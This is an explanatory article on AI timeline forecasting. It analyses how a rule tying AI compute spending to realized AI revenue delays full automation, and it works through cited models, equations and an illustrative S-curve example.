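# Funding AI growth from AI revenue: how a reinvestment rule works in timeline models and how much it delays full automation

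## What it means for AI to pay for its own growth

AI timeline models are mathematical models that forecast when artificial intelligence will be able to do some large share of human work. In many of them, developers spend money on computing power, or "compute", which includes chips and the data centers and electricity needed to run them. More compute lets developers train more capable AI systems and run more copies of them. The systems' capability then determines which tasks AI can take over from people. To forecast a date with such a model, a forecaster has to specify how much developers will spend on AI in each year the forecast covers.

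A reinvestment rule sets AI spending in each period at a fixed multiple of what AI products have already earned. AI pays for its own growth under this rule, since budgets rise only as deployed systems bring in revenue. Other modelers let spending follow a trend, or let investors spend ahead of sales because they anticipate the payoff.

### Why the spending path moves the date

AI improves both because developers use more computing power and because researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good system with less of it. Modelers combine the two in one quantity, effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), a report for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), treats the effective compute of the largest training run as the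 product of three factors: the quality of the software, the amount of computation a dollar buys, and the number of dollars spent. If all three double in a year, effective compute grows eightfold, but it grows only fourfold if spending stays flat while the other two double.

The software factor is large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 over seven years, or about 2.5 times a year. So one might hope that better algorithms would keep AI improving while spending is low.

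In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model algorithmic progress as the result of experiments that use compute, so a slowdown in spending slows both compute growth and algorithmic progress. They measure AI ability by "time horizon", the length of software task (in human working time) that an AI agent completes with a given reliability. Because time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, their model implies that halving compute growth would halve time horizon growth. Under OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, which slows from about 2028, the model predicts that AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

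Those delays depend on the model's strong assumption that AI researchers cannot speed up algorithmic work without more compute. If they could, tight budgets would cause less delay. The effect is smaller in the *AI Futures Model* (2025), where software accounts for most of the progress in most simulations. Assuming slower growth in the leading project's compute and staff delays its date for superhuman coding by about a year. The spending path matters in both models, but they use different milestones and different slowdowns, so one to seven years is not a range of estimates for the same delay.

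The date also depends on which work the forecaster counts. Full automation means AI able to do every task in a stated pool of work, and that pool varies widely between models. One milestone in the *AI Futures Model* covers only the coding work of a single AI project. Davidson's pool is all cognitive work in the world economy, which AI must be able to "readily" automate. This requires enough computing power to replace everyone now doing the tasks. It must also be profitable for organizations to rearrange their work around the AI, and possible within a year if they made it a priority. They do not need to have made the change already.

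Davidson estimates that AI able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, but developers cannot buy chips with this potential value. A reinvestment rule counts only realized revenue, which is the money customers have paid for AI products, and excludes forecasts, valuations and estimates of what the technology might be worth. Useful AI therefore provides no funding under the rule until customers pay for it.

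### Three funding rules

The simplest assumption is a fixed trend, in which spending, or the compute it buys, grows at a rate the modeler chooses in advance, whatever AI earns. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of agreements to restrain AI, assumes that compute doubles every six months. In the slower version from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "Bio Anchors" report, which Davidson's full-length *Takeoff speeds report* describes, spending on a training run doubles every two and a half years until it reaches 1% of US GDP, then grows at 3% a year. A trend rule is easy to fit to history and needs no theory of who pays or why. Its weakness is that it ignores revenue. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that past exponential growth will continue only if revenue grows fast enough with compute to justify the cost.

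The reinvestment rule ties spending to past revenue instead. For example, developers spend a dollar on compute this year for every dollar AI products earned last year. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) has a similar rule, in which AI companies reinvest some share of their operating profit and can add outside finance up to a cap on borrowing. Profit is a tighter constraint than revenue because the cost of serving customers is subtracted first, but outside finance loosens that constraint.

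Under a foresight rule, investors decide how much to spend now based on the future value they correctly expect AI to produce. They might invest $100 billion this year because they know the finished system will repay it, even if AI has brought in almost no revenue so far. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the best-known model of this kind, heavy investment comes before AI generates much value. Investors who overestimate AI's future value also spend ahead of revenue, but they are not following the foresight rule because their expectations are wrong, and they may stop when the sales fail to appear.

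Davidson's model is a trend rule with two phases. At first the inputs to AI progress grow at roughly their recent rates, about 4% a year for the people and equipment in hardware research and 20% for the people in software research. The second phase begins at what Davidson calls "wake up", when governments, technology companies and militaries recognize AI's value. The model assumes this happens when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. Growth then rises to 17% for hardware research and 25% for software research. Spending on the largest training run grows at 97%, which compounds to about 2.6-fold a year, while developers take a rising share of the world's chips. Once they can't raise that share any further, spending growth slows to about 22%, a doubling roughly every three years.

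Only the rates before wake-up are extrapolated from AI's recent history. For the later rates, Davidson assumed that the limit would be how fast the world could make chips, not how much anyone would pay. He drew on the growth of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, munitions output in the Second World War, and the time it takes to build a chip factory. The *Takeoff speeds report* calls the resulting numbers "wild guesses".

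AI revenue plays almost no direct role in Davidson's model. In a footnote, Davidson says that two things could drive the faster spending, companies reinvesting what their AI products earn and impressive demonstrations attracting outside money, but that the model covers neither in detail. The model triggers this faster spending, called wake-up, when AI is able to do 6% of tasks. If 20% of tasks are worth $10 trillion a year, 6% would be worth around $3 trillion, but wake-up can happen even if customers have paid none of it. AI's economic success does affect training spending in one way, because the model treats that spending as a share of world GDP. If automation lifts GDP growth from 3% to 7%, spending growth also rises by four points. This feedback depends on growth in the whole economy, not on the revenue of companies selling AI. Davidson lists the missing treatment of investors' incentives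 among the model's limitations.

A preset path can also be wrong. Davidson's median date for full automation of cognitive work was 2043. According to the *AI Futures Model*, compute and algorithms then both improved faster than Davidson expected, and Davidson's model with newer data gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### Once round the loop

Under the reinvestment rule, AI revenue funds AI growth. A company sells access to an AI model and spends the revenue on chips, either buying them or renting them from a data center operator. Once the chips are running, some serve customers and the rest train a better model. The better model can do work the old one could not, or do the same work more cheaply, so customers buy more and the company starts the next round with a larger budget.

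When a company spends its AI revenue on more compute, whether its growth speeds up or slows down depends on how much revenue the added compute brings in. If doubling compute more than doubles revenue, each round of reinvestment is a bigger multiple of the last. If it less than doubles revenue, growth slows from round to round, even though every round may still leave the company richer.

Cunningham and colleagues list this among the feedback loops that could speed up AI, in which capability raises output, output pays for compute, and compute raises capability. Output can mean the GDP of a whole economy or the revenue of one AI firm, and they think the firm-level loop is clearly under way. But they leave the economic loops out of their data analysis, partly for simplicity and partly because they expect the larger ones to run more slowly than the loop in which AI improves AI research.

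OpenAI's finance chief similarly writes in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that revenue funds the next wave of compute (Friar, 2026). Friar reports that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, roughly tripling each year. Its annualized revenue (the current pace of sales, scaled up to a year) grew at about the same rate, from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion.

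A reinvestment loop would produce this, but so would outside investors buying the compute and revenue following. Other remarks from the company partly support the second explanation. Friar notes that OpenAI has to commit to compute years in advance, which is hard to reconcile with a strict policy of earning the money first. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (July 2026) lists private capital and commercial partnerships alongside product revenue as supports for growth. Epoch AI reports testimony from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times the 2025 amount and more than double the annualized revenue Friar gives for 2025. Either revenue had to grow very fast within the year or somebody else had to cover the difference.

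### Earning first and borrowing first

A hypothetical example shows how outside money changes the date of full automation. Two firms each had $1 billion in sales last year, and each spends all of its sales revenue on compute the following year. Every dollar spent on compute brings in $2 of sales by the end of that year. To automate all the work in their market, a firm needs $16 billion of compute in a single year.

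The first firm can spend only what it has earned. Its annual budgets are $1 billion, $2 billion, $4 billion, $8 billion and $16 billion, so it reaches $16 billion in year five. The second firm can also borrow, from lenders who correctly foresee what the finished system will earn. Chip suppliers can deliver it at most $4 billion worth of compute in the first year and $16 billion in the second. In year one it borrows $3 billion to spend $4 billion, and earns $8 billion. In year two it borrows another $8 billion to spend $16 billion, and that year's sales of $32 billion easily cover the debt. The two firms have the same technology and customers, so the three-year gap comes entirely from the first firm's early shortage of cash.

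The gap is very sensitive to how much a dollar of compute earns:

| Sales per dollar of compute | Firm that earns first | Firm that borrows | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | year 3 | year 2 | 1 year |
| $2.00 | year 5 | year 2 | 3 years |
| $1.20 | year 17 | year 2 | 15 years |

At $1 or less the firm that earns first never arrives, because its budget stops growing or shrinks. (The borrower's dates assume that lenders still come forward when sales are that thin, which they might not.)

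Progress in algorithms and chips narrows the gap. Suppose sales return to $2 per dollar spent, but the compute bill for full automation halves every year, from $16 billion in year one to $8 billion in year two and $4 billion in year three. The firm that earns first now succeeds in year three, only a year after the borrower. But it avoids paying for these improvements only if they come from elsewhere. If they depend on its own experiments, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, a shortage of cash also slows its progress on algorithms.

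Real AI companies fall somewhere between these two firms, and no real market will return $2 on every dollar forever. If AI spending has to wait for realized revenue, how much does that delay full automation, and what does the length of the delay depend on?

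## Writing the rule as equations

The two firms in the example reinvest all their sales, and it is clear which sales belong to each firm. A modeler who writes the same rule for the real AI industry has to decide whose revenue counts, what to subtract from it, how much outside money to allow, and whether compute lasts beyond the year in which it is bought.

### Whose revenue counts

The narrowest choice is the revenue of a single lab. This matches how companies set budgets, and it is the loop that Friar describes at OpenAI. But one lab can grow at another's expense. Anthropic's revenue rose faster than OpenAI's partly because Anthropic was catching up, so *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) combines the two companies' revenue to measure their overall growth. Labs can also take computing power from other users. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most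 AI compute (yet)*, OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their compute faster than the world total has grown, and much of the world's AI compute still goes elsewhere. Once they hold most of the supply, their compute can grow only about as fast as the industry builds more. A rule fitted to one lab's recent growth would project its gains from rivals and from other compute users forward indefinitely.

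Adding up all the labs removes the transfers between rivals, but the labs' accounts aren't directly comparable. You and Bye note that when a customer buys AI use through a cloud platform, OpenAI records only its share as revenue, while Anthropic records the full price. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Google DeepMind and Meta's lab typically receive compute from their parent companies, so their budgets need not depend on AI sales.

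A whole-industry figure would include cloud companies, chipmakers and firms that build software on top of AI models, so it can count the same dollar several times. If a customer pays a software firm $10, the firm pays a lab $6 of it, and the lab pays a cloud company $4 of that, the three sellers report $20 of revenue from $10 of demand. Investment can also show up as revenue. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how a cloud company buys shares in a lab, the lab spends the money on that company's computers, and the cloud company records a sale. A rule based on total industry revenue would treat this as money AI had earned, although it came from an investor. A modeler who wants a figure for the whole industry should therefore count only what final customers pay.

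The widest base is GDP. In the economy-wide version of their loop, Cunningham and colleagues assume that 1% more output brings 1% more investment in compute. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) also assume that higher output funds further research. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produce runaway growth within six years.

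For a model in which AI funds its own growth, the combined revenue of the leading labs is probably the best compromise, as long as the modeler corrects for the differences in bookkeeping. The argument for using GDP instead is that AI sellers collect only a small share of the value AI creates, and the people who receive the rest might invest it. But they would have to decide to put that money into AI, and a reinvestment rule is supposed to describe funding that doesn't depend on such decisions. AI revenue is also so small relative to world output that sales could double without noticeably changing a budget set as a share of GDP.

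### What to subtract first

Suppose a lab earns $10 billion, pays $5 billion for the compute that serves its customers, and spends $3 billion on salaries and other running costs. It has $10 billion to reinvest if the rule uses gross revenue, $5 billion if the rule uses gross profit (revenue minus the cost of serving customers), and $2 billion if the rule uses operating cash flow (revenue minus all running costs).

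The first subtraction matters much more for AI companies than for traditional software companies, which spend very little to serve another user. An interviewee in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* explains that using AI ten times as heavily costs the provider roughly ten times as much. If the model covers only the compute used to develop new systems, gross profit is the better base, since the lab has already spent the rest of its revenue on serving customers. If the model covers all compute, gross revenue is the better base, because the $5 billion serving bill is then part of the spending the rule is meant to explain.

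Operating cash flow comes closest to what a company could spend without outside funding, but it is hard to use for a young industry. Under a strict cash-flow rule, a lab that loses money buys no compute, yet labs kept buying it throughout their loss-making years. Profits are recent even at Anthropic, which declared its second quarter of 2026 profitable and expected the same for the third, according to a Financial Times story that Willison (2026) summarizes. If a lab deducts the cost of training new models before it reports a profit, it has already subtracted spending that the rule is meant to predict, so the modeler has to add the training costs back. Few labs publish enough information to do this, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) calls labs a particularly opaque part of the industry.

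### Outside money and lasting equipment

A modeler can forbid outside finance, allow a fixed amount per dollar of revenue, or set a cap and charge interest. Forbidding it is the purest version of the rule but describes recent years poorly. In November 2025, with less than $9 billion in annualized revenue, Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt raised for this buildout, more than five times Anthropic's annualized revenue at the time of the announcement.

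The same deal shows why a cap is difficult to choose. Any cap of a few times past revenue would have ruled it out. Lenders relied on Anthropic's promised future payments and on the chip supplier Broadcom, which agreed to cover part of the losses if Anthropic stopped paying. They charged 5.75% on the largest portion of the chip debt, which Broadcom backed, and 8.5% on a smaller portion that it did not. A modeler could raise the cap to match what lenders expect the lab to earn, but the budget would then depend on forecasts, making the model a version of the foresight rule.

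The last choice is whether the money rents compute or buys it. If labs rent by the year, this year's computing power depends only on this year's budget and prices. If they own their chips, computing power is a stock of new chips plus those that survive from earlier years. Epoch AI uses a stock in GATE, with chips that wear out quickly and extra costs for expanding fast. When compute is a stock, better software improves every chip in it, while better hardware improves only the new ones.

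How much this matters depends on how fast spending grows. Suppose a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year and chips never wear out. If spending triples every year, each year's purchases add 4.2 times as much computing power as the previous year's, and the newest purchases make up about 76% of the stock. Renting and owning are then much alike. If spending is flat, the newest purchases make up only 29%. An owner whose revenue stalls still has the other 71%, while a renter has only what this year's budget can pay for. Actual contracts fall in between. Anthropic's chip lease runs for five years, so the company pays in installments like a renter but can't easily stop paying when revenue falls.

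### A published version of the rule

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* combines most of these choices. The paper asks whether AI capability could become infinite in a finite time, and money enters because capital buys computing power, energy and data. Capital, K, changes at the rate

dK/dt = ρΠ + F − κF − δK − χ

The terms on the right are:

- ρΠ, reinvested profit. Π is operating profit from AI products, and ρ is the share the owners put back instead of paying out. (The paper writes this share as s, a letter that stands for the spending ratio in the model further on.)
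- F, outside finance. A cap limits it to a fixed multiple of existing capital, so a company with twice the capital can raise twice as much.
- κF, the cost of that finance. If κ is 0.1, ten cents of every dollar raised go to financing costs and ninety cents add to capital.
- δK, depreciation, the value that equipment loses as it ages.
- χ, operating and compliance costs, which rise as AI becomes more capable and companies deploy it more widely.

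Capital takes time to become computing power. Orders join a backlog, q, which changes at the rate dq/dt = ι − μq, where ι is new orders and μ is the rate at which the backlog turns into working capacity. With μ equal to 1 per year, the average wait is one year, but each order arrives gradually, with about 63% delivered within the first year. Chips and electricity also cost more per unit as buyers order more of them, and rapid expansion adds installation costs.

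The paper subtracts operating expenses when it calculates Π, then subtracts operating costs again as χ. It also subtracts the price of new equipment from profit, although the reinvested profit is meant to buy that equipment. Anyone filling in the equation from company accounts would have to make sure that each cost appears only once. The equation also doesn't track accumulated debt, so a company pays for finance when it raises money but never has to repay that money.

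The main result about money is that capital grows at most exponentially in the long run. New finance can't exceed a fixed multiple of capital, and the paper assumes that profit has diminishing returns to capital. Everything that adds to capital is then at most proportional to capital, so capital can't grow faster than exponentially. The paper only sketches the proof, and the step about profit is open to question because it assumes diminishing returns to compute, energy, data and labor, but not to AI capability. If more capital also makes the AI more capable, profit might rise more than proportionally for a while.

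Even if the result holds, it does not give a date, because a quantity that grows exponentially can double every month or every twenty years. The paper gives no numerical values for the reinvested share, the finance cap, the cost of finance or the backlog rate, though it suggests estimating them from company accounts and financing disclosures. It also leaves systems with fixed delays, such as a one-year wait between earning money and using the chips it buys, to future work.

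### A small illustrative model

A much simpler model is enough to show how the reinvestment rule affects timing. The one below is an illustration, not a published forecast. It has three equations:

I(t) = s × R(t − τ)

E(t) = A(t) × I(t)

R(t) = ceiling × E(t)^β / (E(t)^β + H^β)

The first equation, the reinvestment rule, sets spending on compute in year t to a multiple, s, of the revenue labs earned τ years earlier. The second multiplies that spending by efficiency, A, to get effective compute, E. The third gives the revenue labs earn from effective compute. This revenue rises with E but can never pass the ceiling.

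| Symbol | Meaning | Reference value |
|---|---|---|
| I | Compute spending per year | $0.1 trillion at the start |
| s | Spending ratio: compute spending per dollar of revenue earned one lag earlier | 1 |
| τ | Lag between earning revenue and having the compute it pays for in service | 1 year |
| A | Effective compute per dollar, relative to the start | 1 at the start, then 4.2 times higher each year |
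| E | Effective compute in use, in trillions of dollars' worth at starting efficiency | 0.1 at the start |
| R | Realized revenue per year | $0.1 trillion at the start |
| Ceiling | The most AI sellers could earn from the pool of work | $20 trillion |
| β | Revenue elasticity while revenue is far below the ceiling | 0.5 |
| H | Effective compute at which revenue reaches half the ceiling | About 3,960 |

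Of the earlier options, the illustration uses the combined gross revenue of the leading labs, includes outside finance in s, and treats compute as a yearly rental. Starting revenue is $105 billion a year, the figure You and Bye report for OpenAI and Anthropic together in August 2026. The size of the ceiling comes from an estimate of wages. Efficiency rises 4.2-fold a year because the illustration assumes that each year algorithms become 3 times as efficient and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation.

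The rule can't set spending in the starting year because that spending would depend on revenue from before the model begins. In the illustration, spending starts at $0.1 trillion and stays there until the first reinvested revenue arrives. This figure is plausible given that OpenAI alone expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

In the first year of the loop, the labs spend the $0.1 trillion they earned in the starting year, and each dollar now buys 4.2 times as much effective compute. When revenue is far below the ceiling and β is 0.5, revenue rises with the square root of effective compute. The square root of 4.2 is about 2, so revenue roughly doubles to $0.2 trillion, which becomes the budget for year two.

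Without any gain in efficiency, doubling the budget would raise revenue by only about 41%. Revenue responds even less as AI sellers approach the ceiling. At half the ceiling, a 1% rise in effective compute raises revenue by only 0.25%.

Friar reports that OpenAI's compute and revenue both tripled each year, which allows a rough check on β. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, effective compute grew ninefold while revenue tripled, which gives a β of 0.5. The check is rough because Friar measures compute in gigawatts, which leaves out gains in computation per watt. Revenue also grows when more people adopt existing products, and all of that growth is counted here as an effect of compute.

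The estimate of β also depends on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of 3, 3.5 and 10 times a year for algorithmic progress. With tenfold progress, the same revenue history implies a β of only about 0.32. So a modeler who assumes faster algorithmic progress should usually lower β as well, or the model will no longer fit the historical data used to estimate it.

H has no independent source. At the start, AI earns 0.5% of the ceiling, and with β at 0.5 the third equation reaches the halfway point only when effective compute is about 40,000 times higher. If β is 0.6 the multiple is about 6,800, and if β is 0.4 it is about 560,000. The illustration extrapolates a relationship observed at $0.1 trillion of revenue across a 200-fold increase, so small errors in β cause very large errors in H. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* calls for more research on how revenue scales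 with spending on compute, and H is the number that would benefit most.

### The simplifications that matter most

The illustration's biggest simplification is that efficiency improves regardless of spending. Even if spending stayed at $0.1 trillion, efficiency gains alone would raise revenue to half the ceiling in a little over seven years, so a shortage of cash can't cause a very long delay. In Epoch AI's GATE model, the growth of both hardware and software efficiency depends on how much the economy invests in research, and further gains can become harder as efficiency rises. The illustration leaves out this link between spending and efficiency, so it probably understates the delay.

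The model also uses revenue as a stand-in for automation. If labs compete hard on price, revenue could stay far below the wages AI replaces even when AI does all the work in the pool. Because revenue approaches the ceiling without reaching it, a modeler also has to choose what share of the ceiling counts as full automation. That choice has a large effect, since reaching 90% of the ceiling takes 81 times as much effective compute as reaching half.

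The equations don't limit how fast the world can make chips. With s at 1, spending approaches $20 trillion a year as revenue nears the ceiling, about twenty times Epoch AI's figure of roughly $1 trillion for current AI capital spending. Chip prices would surely rise long before that. Leaving this out makes the model run too fast in its later years, and the free efficiency gains add to this error.

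The rule also makes outside finance too easy to get. Raising s to 2 adds a dollar of outside money for every dollar of revenue, and the lab never has to repay it. Even s = 1 is optimistic for a lab with no investors, because spending all its revenue on compute would leave nothing for staff. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went to researchers' salaries.

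Using a single quantity for all effective compute probably introduces less error. Labs divide their compute between training models and running them, and GATE tracks the two separately, but labs can partly trade one for the other. Epoch AI estimates that, within a limited range, a lab can make up for a tenfold cut in training compute by using 10 to 100 times more compute to run the model. Beyond that range, a model that is too small for a task will fail at it however long it runs, and a lab that spends too much of its budget on serving customers will stop developing new abilities to sell.

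## Why spending follows an S-curve, and when it stalls

Under the reinvestment rule, spending follows the same path as revenue, one lag later. In the illustration, revenue starts at 0.5% of its ceiling and multiplies every year while it is far below that ceiling. Growth then slows as labs run out of new work to sell. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that exponential growth often ends this way. A limiting effect that starts out tiny, such as overcrowding in an animal population, eventually dominates, so the exponential is only the first part of an S-curve.

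### Growth far below the ceiling

Far below the ceiling, each 1% rise in effective compute raises revenue by about β%. Effective compute rises because a dollar buys more of it each year and because the budget grows, and this year's budget grows by the same factor as last year's revenue. If G is the factor by which revenue multiplies each year once growth has settled down, then

G = (4.2 × G)^β, so G = 4.2^(β/(1 − β))

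With β at 0.5 the exponent is 1, and revenue grows 4.2-fold a year. With β at 0.3 the exponent is 3/7, and revenue grows only 1.85-fold. The same result is simpler with growth rates written as natural logarithms, because rates then add where factors multiply:

g = βa / (1 − β)

Here a is the growth rate of efficiency (about 1.44, the logarithm of 4.2) and g is the growth rate of both revenue and spending.

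The division by 1 − β comes from reinvestment. If labs froze their budgets, efficiency gains alone would raise revenue at the rate βa. With β at 0.5, revenue would grow about 2.05-fold a year with frozen budgets and 4.2-fold with reinvestment. With β at 0.3, meaning customers respond more weakly to better AI, reinvestment raises growth only from 1.54-fold to 1.85-fold a year.

The steady growth rate rises very steeply as β approaches 1. It is 28-fold a year at β = 0.7 and about 400,000-fold at β = 0.9, although at 0.9 revenue would reach the ceiling long before growth got that fast.

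Efficiency growth is uncertain too. The illustration assumes that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year, while Epoch AI estimates 1.49 times for the chips sold from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.36 to 1.66. If algorithms still improve threefold a year and β is 0.5, revenue grows 4.1-fold to 5-fold a year across that interval. The gains were also uneven, with almost none until mid-2024 and then roughly a doubling each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a faster trend, with the price of a given benchmark score falling 5-fold to 10-fold a year. But that decline partly reflects economic forces, and a lab that cuts its prices doesn't get more compute for its money.

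A growth rate of 4.2-fold is somewhat above the leading labs' current rates. Epoch AI reports that compute spending is growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. Both labs have had help from outside funding.

The spending ratio, s, does not appear in the formula. If labs spend $2 for every dollar they earned the year before, instead of $1, they get twice the effective compute from the same revenue. Efficiency gains would have produced the same doubling in about six months, so once the effect of the starting point fades, the whole path runs about six months earlier. This holds for any β below 1. To raise the growth rate, outside investors would have to put in more per dollar of revenue each year than the year before.

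Without efficiency gains, growth eventually stops. Suppose labs have $0.1 trillion in revenue, β is 0.5 and s rises from 1 to 2. Revenue rises to about $0.14 trillion in the first year, $0.17 trillion in the second and $0.18 trillion in the third, then settles at $0.2 trillion. Each budget increase raises revenue by less than the last, until revenue is just enough to support the same budget again.

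### The reference run

The third equation of the illustration is easier to follow with f as the share of the ceiling that labs have reached. The ratio f/(1 − f) starts at about 0.005, and each year it multiplies by

(4.2 × last year's growth factor for revenue)^β

In year one revenue roughly doubles, to $0.20 trillion, so the budget in year two is 2.04 times larger. The ratio then rises by a factor of √(4.2 × 2.04), or about 2.93, and revenue reaches $0.59 trillion. The table continues the calculation with all the reference values. Its last column shows a variant in which revenue and spending were already growing 4.2-fold a year before the start.

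| Year | Compute spending ($ trillion) | Revenue ($ trillion) | Growth in revenue | Share of ceiling | Revenue if growth was already steady ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | – | 0.5% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.04× | 1% | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 2.87× | 3% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 1.9 | 3.24× | 9% | 5.3 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 5.6 | 2.94× | 28% | 11.4 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 11.5 | 2.07× | 58% | 16.0 |
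| 6 | 11.5 | 16.0 | 1.39× | 80% | 18.1 |
| 7 | 16.0 | 18.1 | 1.13× | 91% | 19.1 |
| 8 | 18.1 | 19.1 | 1.05× | 95% | 19.6 |

Revenue passes half the ceiling at about year 4.8 and 90% at about year 6.9. It never reaches the loop's steady growth rate of 4.2-fold a year, because the ceiling starts to slow it first. Revenue rises most in year five, by $5.9 trillion, and spending rises most a year later. Investors with foresight would spend far more in the early years, when the rule holds the budget below $1 trillion.

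Near the ceiling, budgets barely grow, and almost all further revenue growth comes from efficiency gains. The gap between revenue and the ceiling then roughly halves each year, from $4.0 trillion in year six to $1.9 trillion in year seven and $0.9 trillion in year eight. This makes the S-curve lopsided, with revenue taking about 1.7 years to rise from 10% to 50% of the ceiling and 2.2 years to rise from 50% to 90%.

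The variant in the last column reaches half the ceiling at year 3.8 and 90% at year 5.9. It runs a year earlier because spending in the starting year is only $24 billion, so labs earn the same $0.1 trillion from less than a quarter of the compute, an advantage equal to one year of efficiency gains. But the variant is a poor match for the labs' current position. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's compute spending at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion in 2026. Together, that is already near the $0.1 trillion at the start of the reference run.

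The choice of β matters much more. At β = 0.3, revenue passes half the ceiling at year 9.3 and 90% of it at year 13.8 (8.9 and 13.4 if growth was already steady). A weak response from customers slows growth both early on and near the ceiling, where the gap closes by only about a third each year.

Spending probably rises too fast in the middle of the reference run. In year four, labs spend 3.2 times as much as the year before and get 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, so their computing power rises about 4.5-fold. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Labs could sustain 4.5-fold growth only while they could still take chips from other users.

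### When the loop runs away or dies out

If β is above 1, doubling effective compute more than doubles revenue, and reinvestment can produce accelerating growth even without efficiency gains. But revenue can also collapse. Suppose β is 1.5, efficiency is constant, and a budget of $100 billion brings in exactly $100 billion. A lab industry that starts with $120 billion of revenue earns $131 billion the next year, then $151 billion, $185 billion, $252 billion and $399 billion. One that starts with $80 billion earns $72 billion, then $61 billion, $47 billion, $32 billion and $18 billion. Revenue grows only if it starts above $100 billion, the stall threshold, because below that level each round of spending earns back less than it cost.

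The two firms, one that earned first and one that borrowed first, both had a β of 1, meaning that sales per dollar of compute are the same at every budget size. Whether the loop grows then depends only on sales per dollar. When β is above 1, it also depends on the size of the budget, so a loan or a few large customers could push an industry permanently past the size it needs to grow.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* has a similar threshold in a simpler version of its capital equation:

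dK/dt = rK^ζ − δK − χ

The first term represents reinvested returns, and its exponent ζ has the same role as β in the illustration. When ζ is below 1, capital levels off. When ζ is above 1, capital grows without limit if it starts above a critical amount and shrinks if it starts below. For example, with ζ at 1.5, r at 0.1, δ at 0.2 and no operating costs, the critical amount is 4 units of capital, where returns and depreciation are both 0.8.

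In that continuous-time equation, runaway capital reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this cannot happen if each trip around a feedback loop takes a fixed time, because only a finite number of trips fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Growth is instead doubly exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The $120 billion industry grows this way, with the logarithm of its distance above the threshold rising 1.5-fold each year. Capital could reach infinity only if the time per trip shrank toward zero quickly enough. Buying and installing chips will always take some time, and longer lags slow the loop further.

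The revenue ceiling ends runaway growth well before revenue gets anywhere near infinity. A 1% rise in effective compute raises revenue by β × (1 − f)%, where f is revenue as a share of the ceiling. If β is 1.5, that increase falls below 1% once revenue passes a third of the ceiling.

Efficiency gains also make a complete stall unlikely. If efficiency rises 4.2-fold while β is 1.5, the threshold falls 74-fold, from $100 billion to about $1.4 billion. The industry that was shrinking from $80 billion would then be far above the threshold.

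OpenAI's compute and revenue history suggested a β of about 0.5, so the industry as a whole is probably not in the runaway case, though it could enter it briefly. Customers may pay almost nothing for AI that completes nine steps of a ten-step job but a great deal for AI that completes all ten, so revenue would jump with a small increase in compute. A forecaster who measured β during such a jump and projected it forward would badly overestimate later growth.

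When people in the industry worry about a stall, they usually mean a loss of outside money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies may sharply cut their investments in scaling if those investments fail to generate revenue. Training compute could then no longer grow fivefold a year, and progress would have to rely more on better algorithms. In the illustration, if such a cut halves s while revenue is growing 4.2-fold a year, growth drops to 3.0-fold, then climbs back to 3.5-fold and 3.9-fold over the next two years. The recovery would be weaker if efficiency depended on what labs spend, which the illustration leaves out.

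### Putting AI research inside the loop

Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition that includes this dependence. They ask when AI progress becomes a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that the growth rate rises as AI improves even if inputs from outside the loop, such as the number of human researchers, stay fixed. With economic feedback included, the condition is that three feedback channels add up to more than one:

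pc/(1 − φ) + y(m + d) + yc(x + k)/(1 − φ) > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage rise in one quantity that follows a 1% rise in another. (The paper uses subscripts instead of separate letters.)

| Letter | What rises by 1% | What responds |
|---|---|---|
| p | AI capability | Pace of algorithmic improvement |
| c | Algorithmic efficiency | AI capability |
| φ | Algorithmic efficiency already achieved | Pace of algorithmic improvement |
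| y | AI capability | Output, or one firm's revenue |
| m | Training compute | AI capability |
| d | Data | AI capability |
| x | Compute for experiments | Pace of algorithmic improvement |
| k | Compute for running AI researchers | Pace of algorithmic improvement |

The term pc/(1 − φ) represents the loop in which AI improves its own algorithms. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements faster. When improvements get harder to find, φ is lower and the loop is weaker. The paper assumes that φ is below 1, since otherwise algorithmic progress would accelerate even without help from AI.

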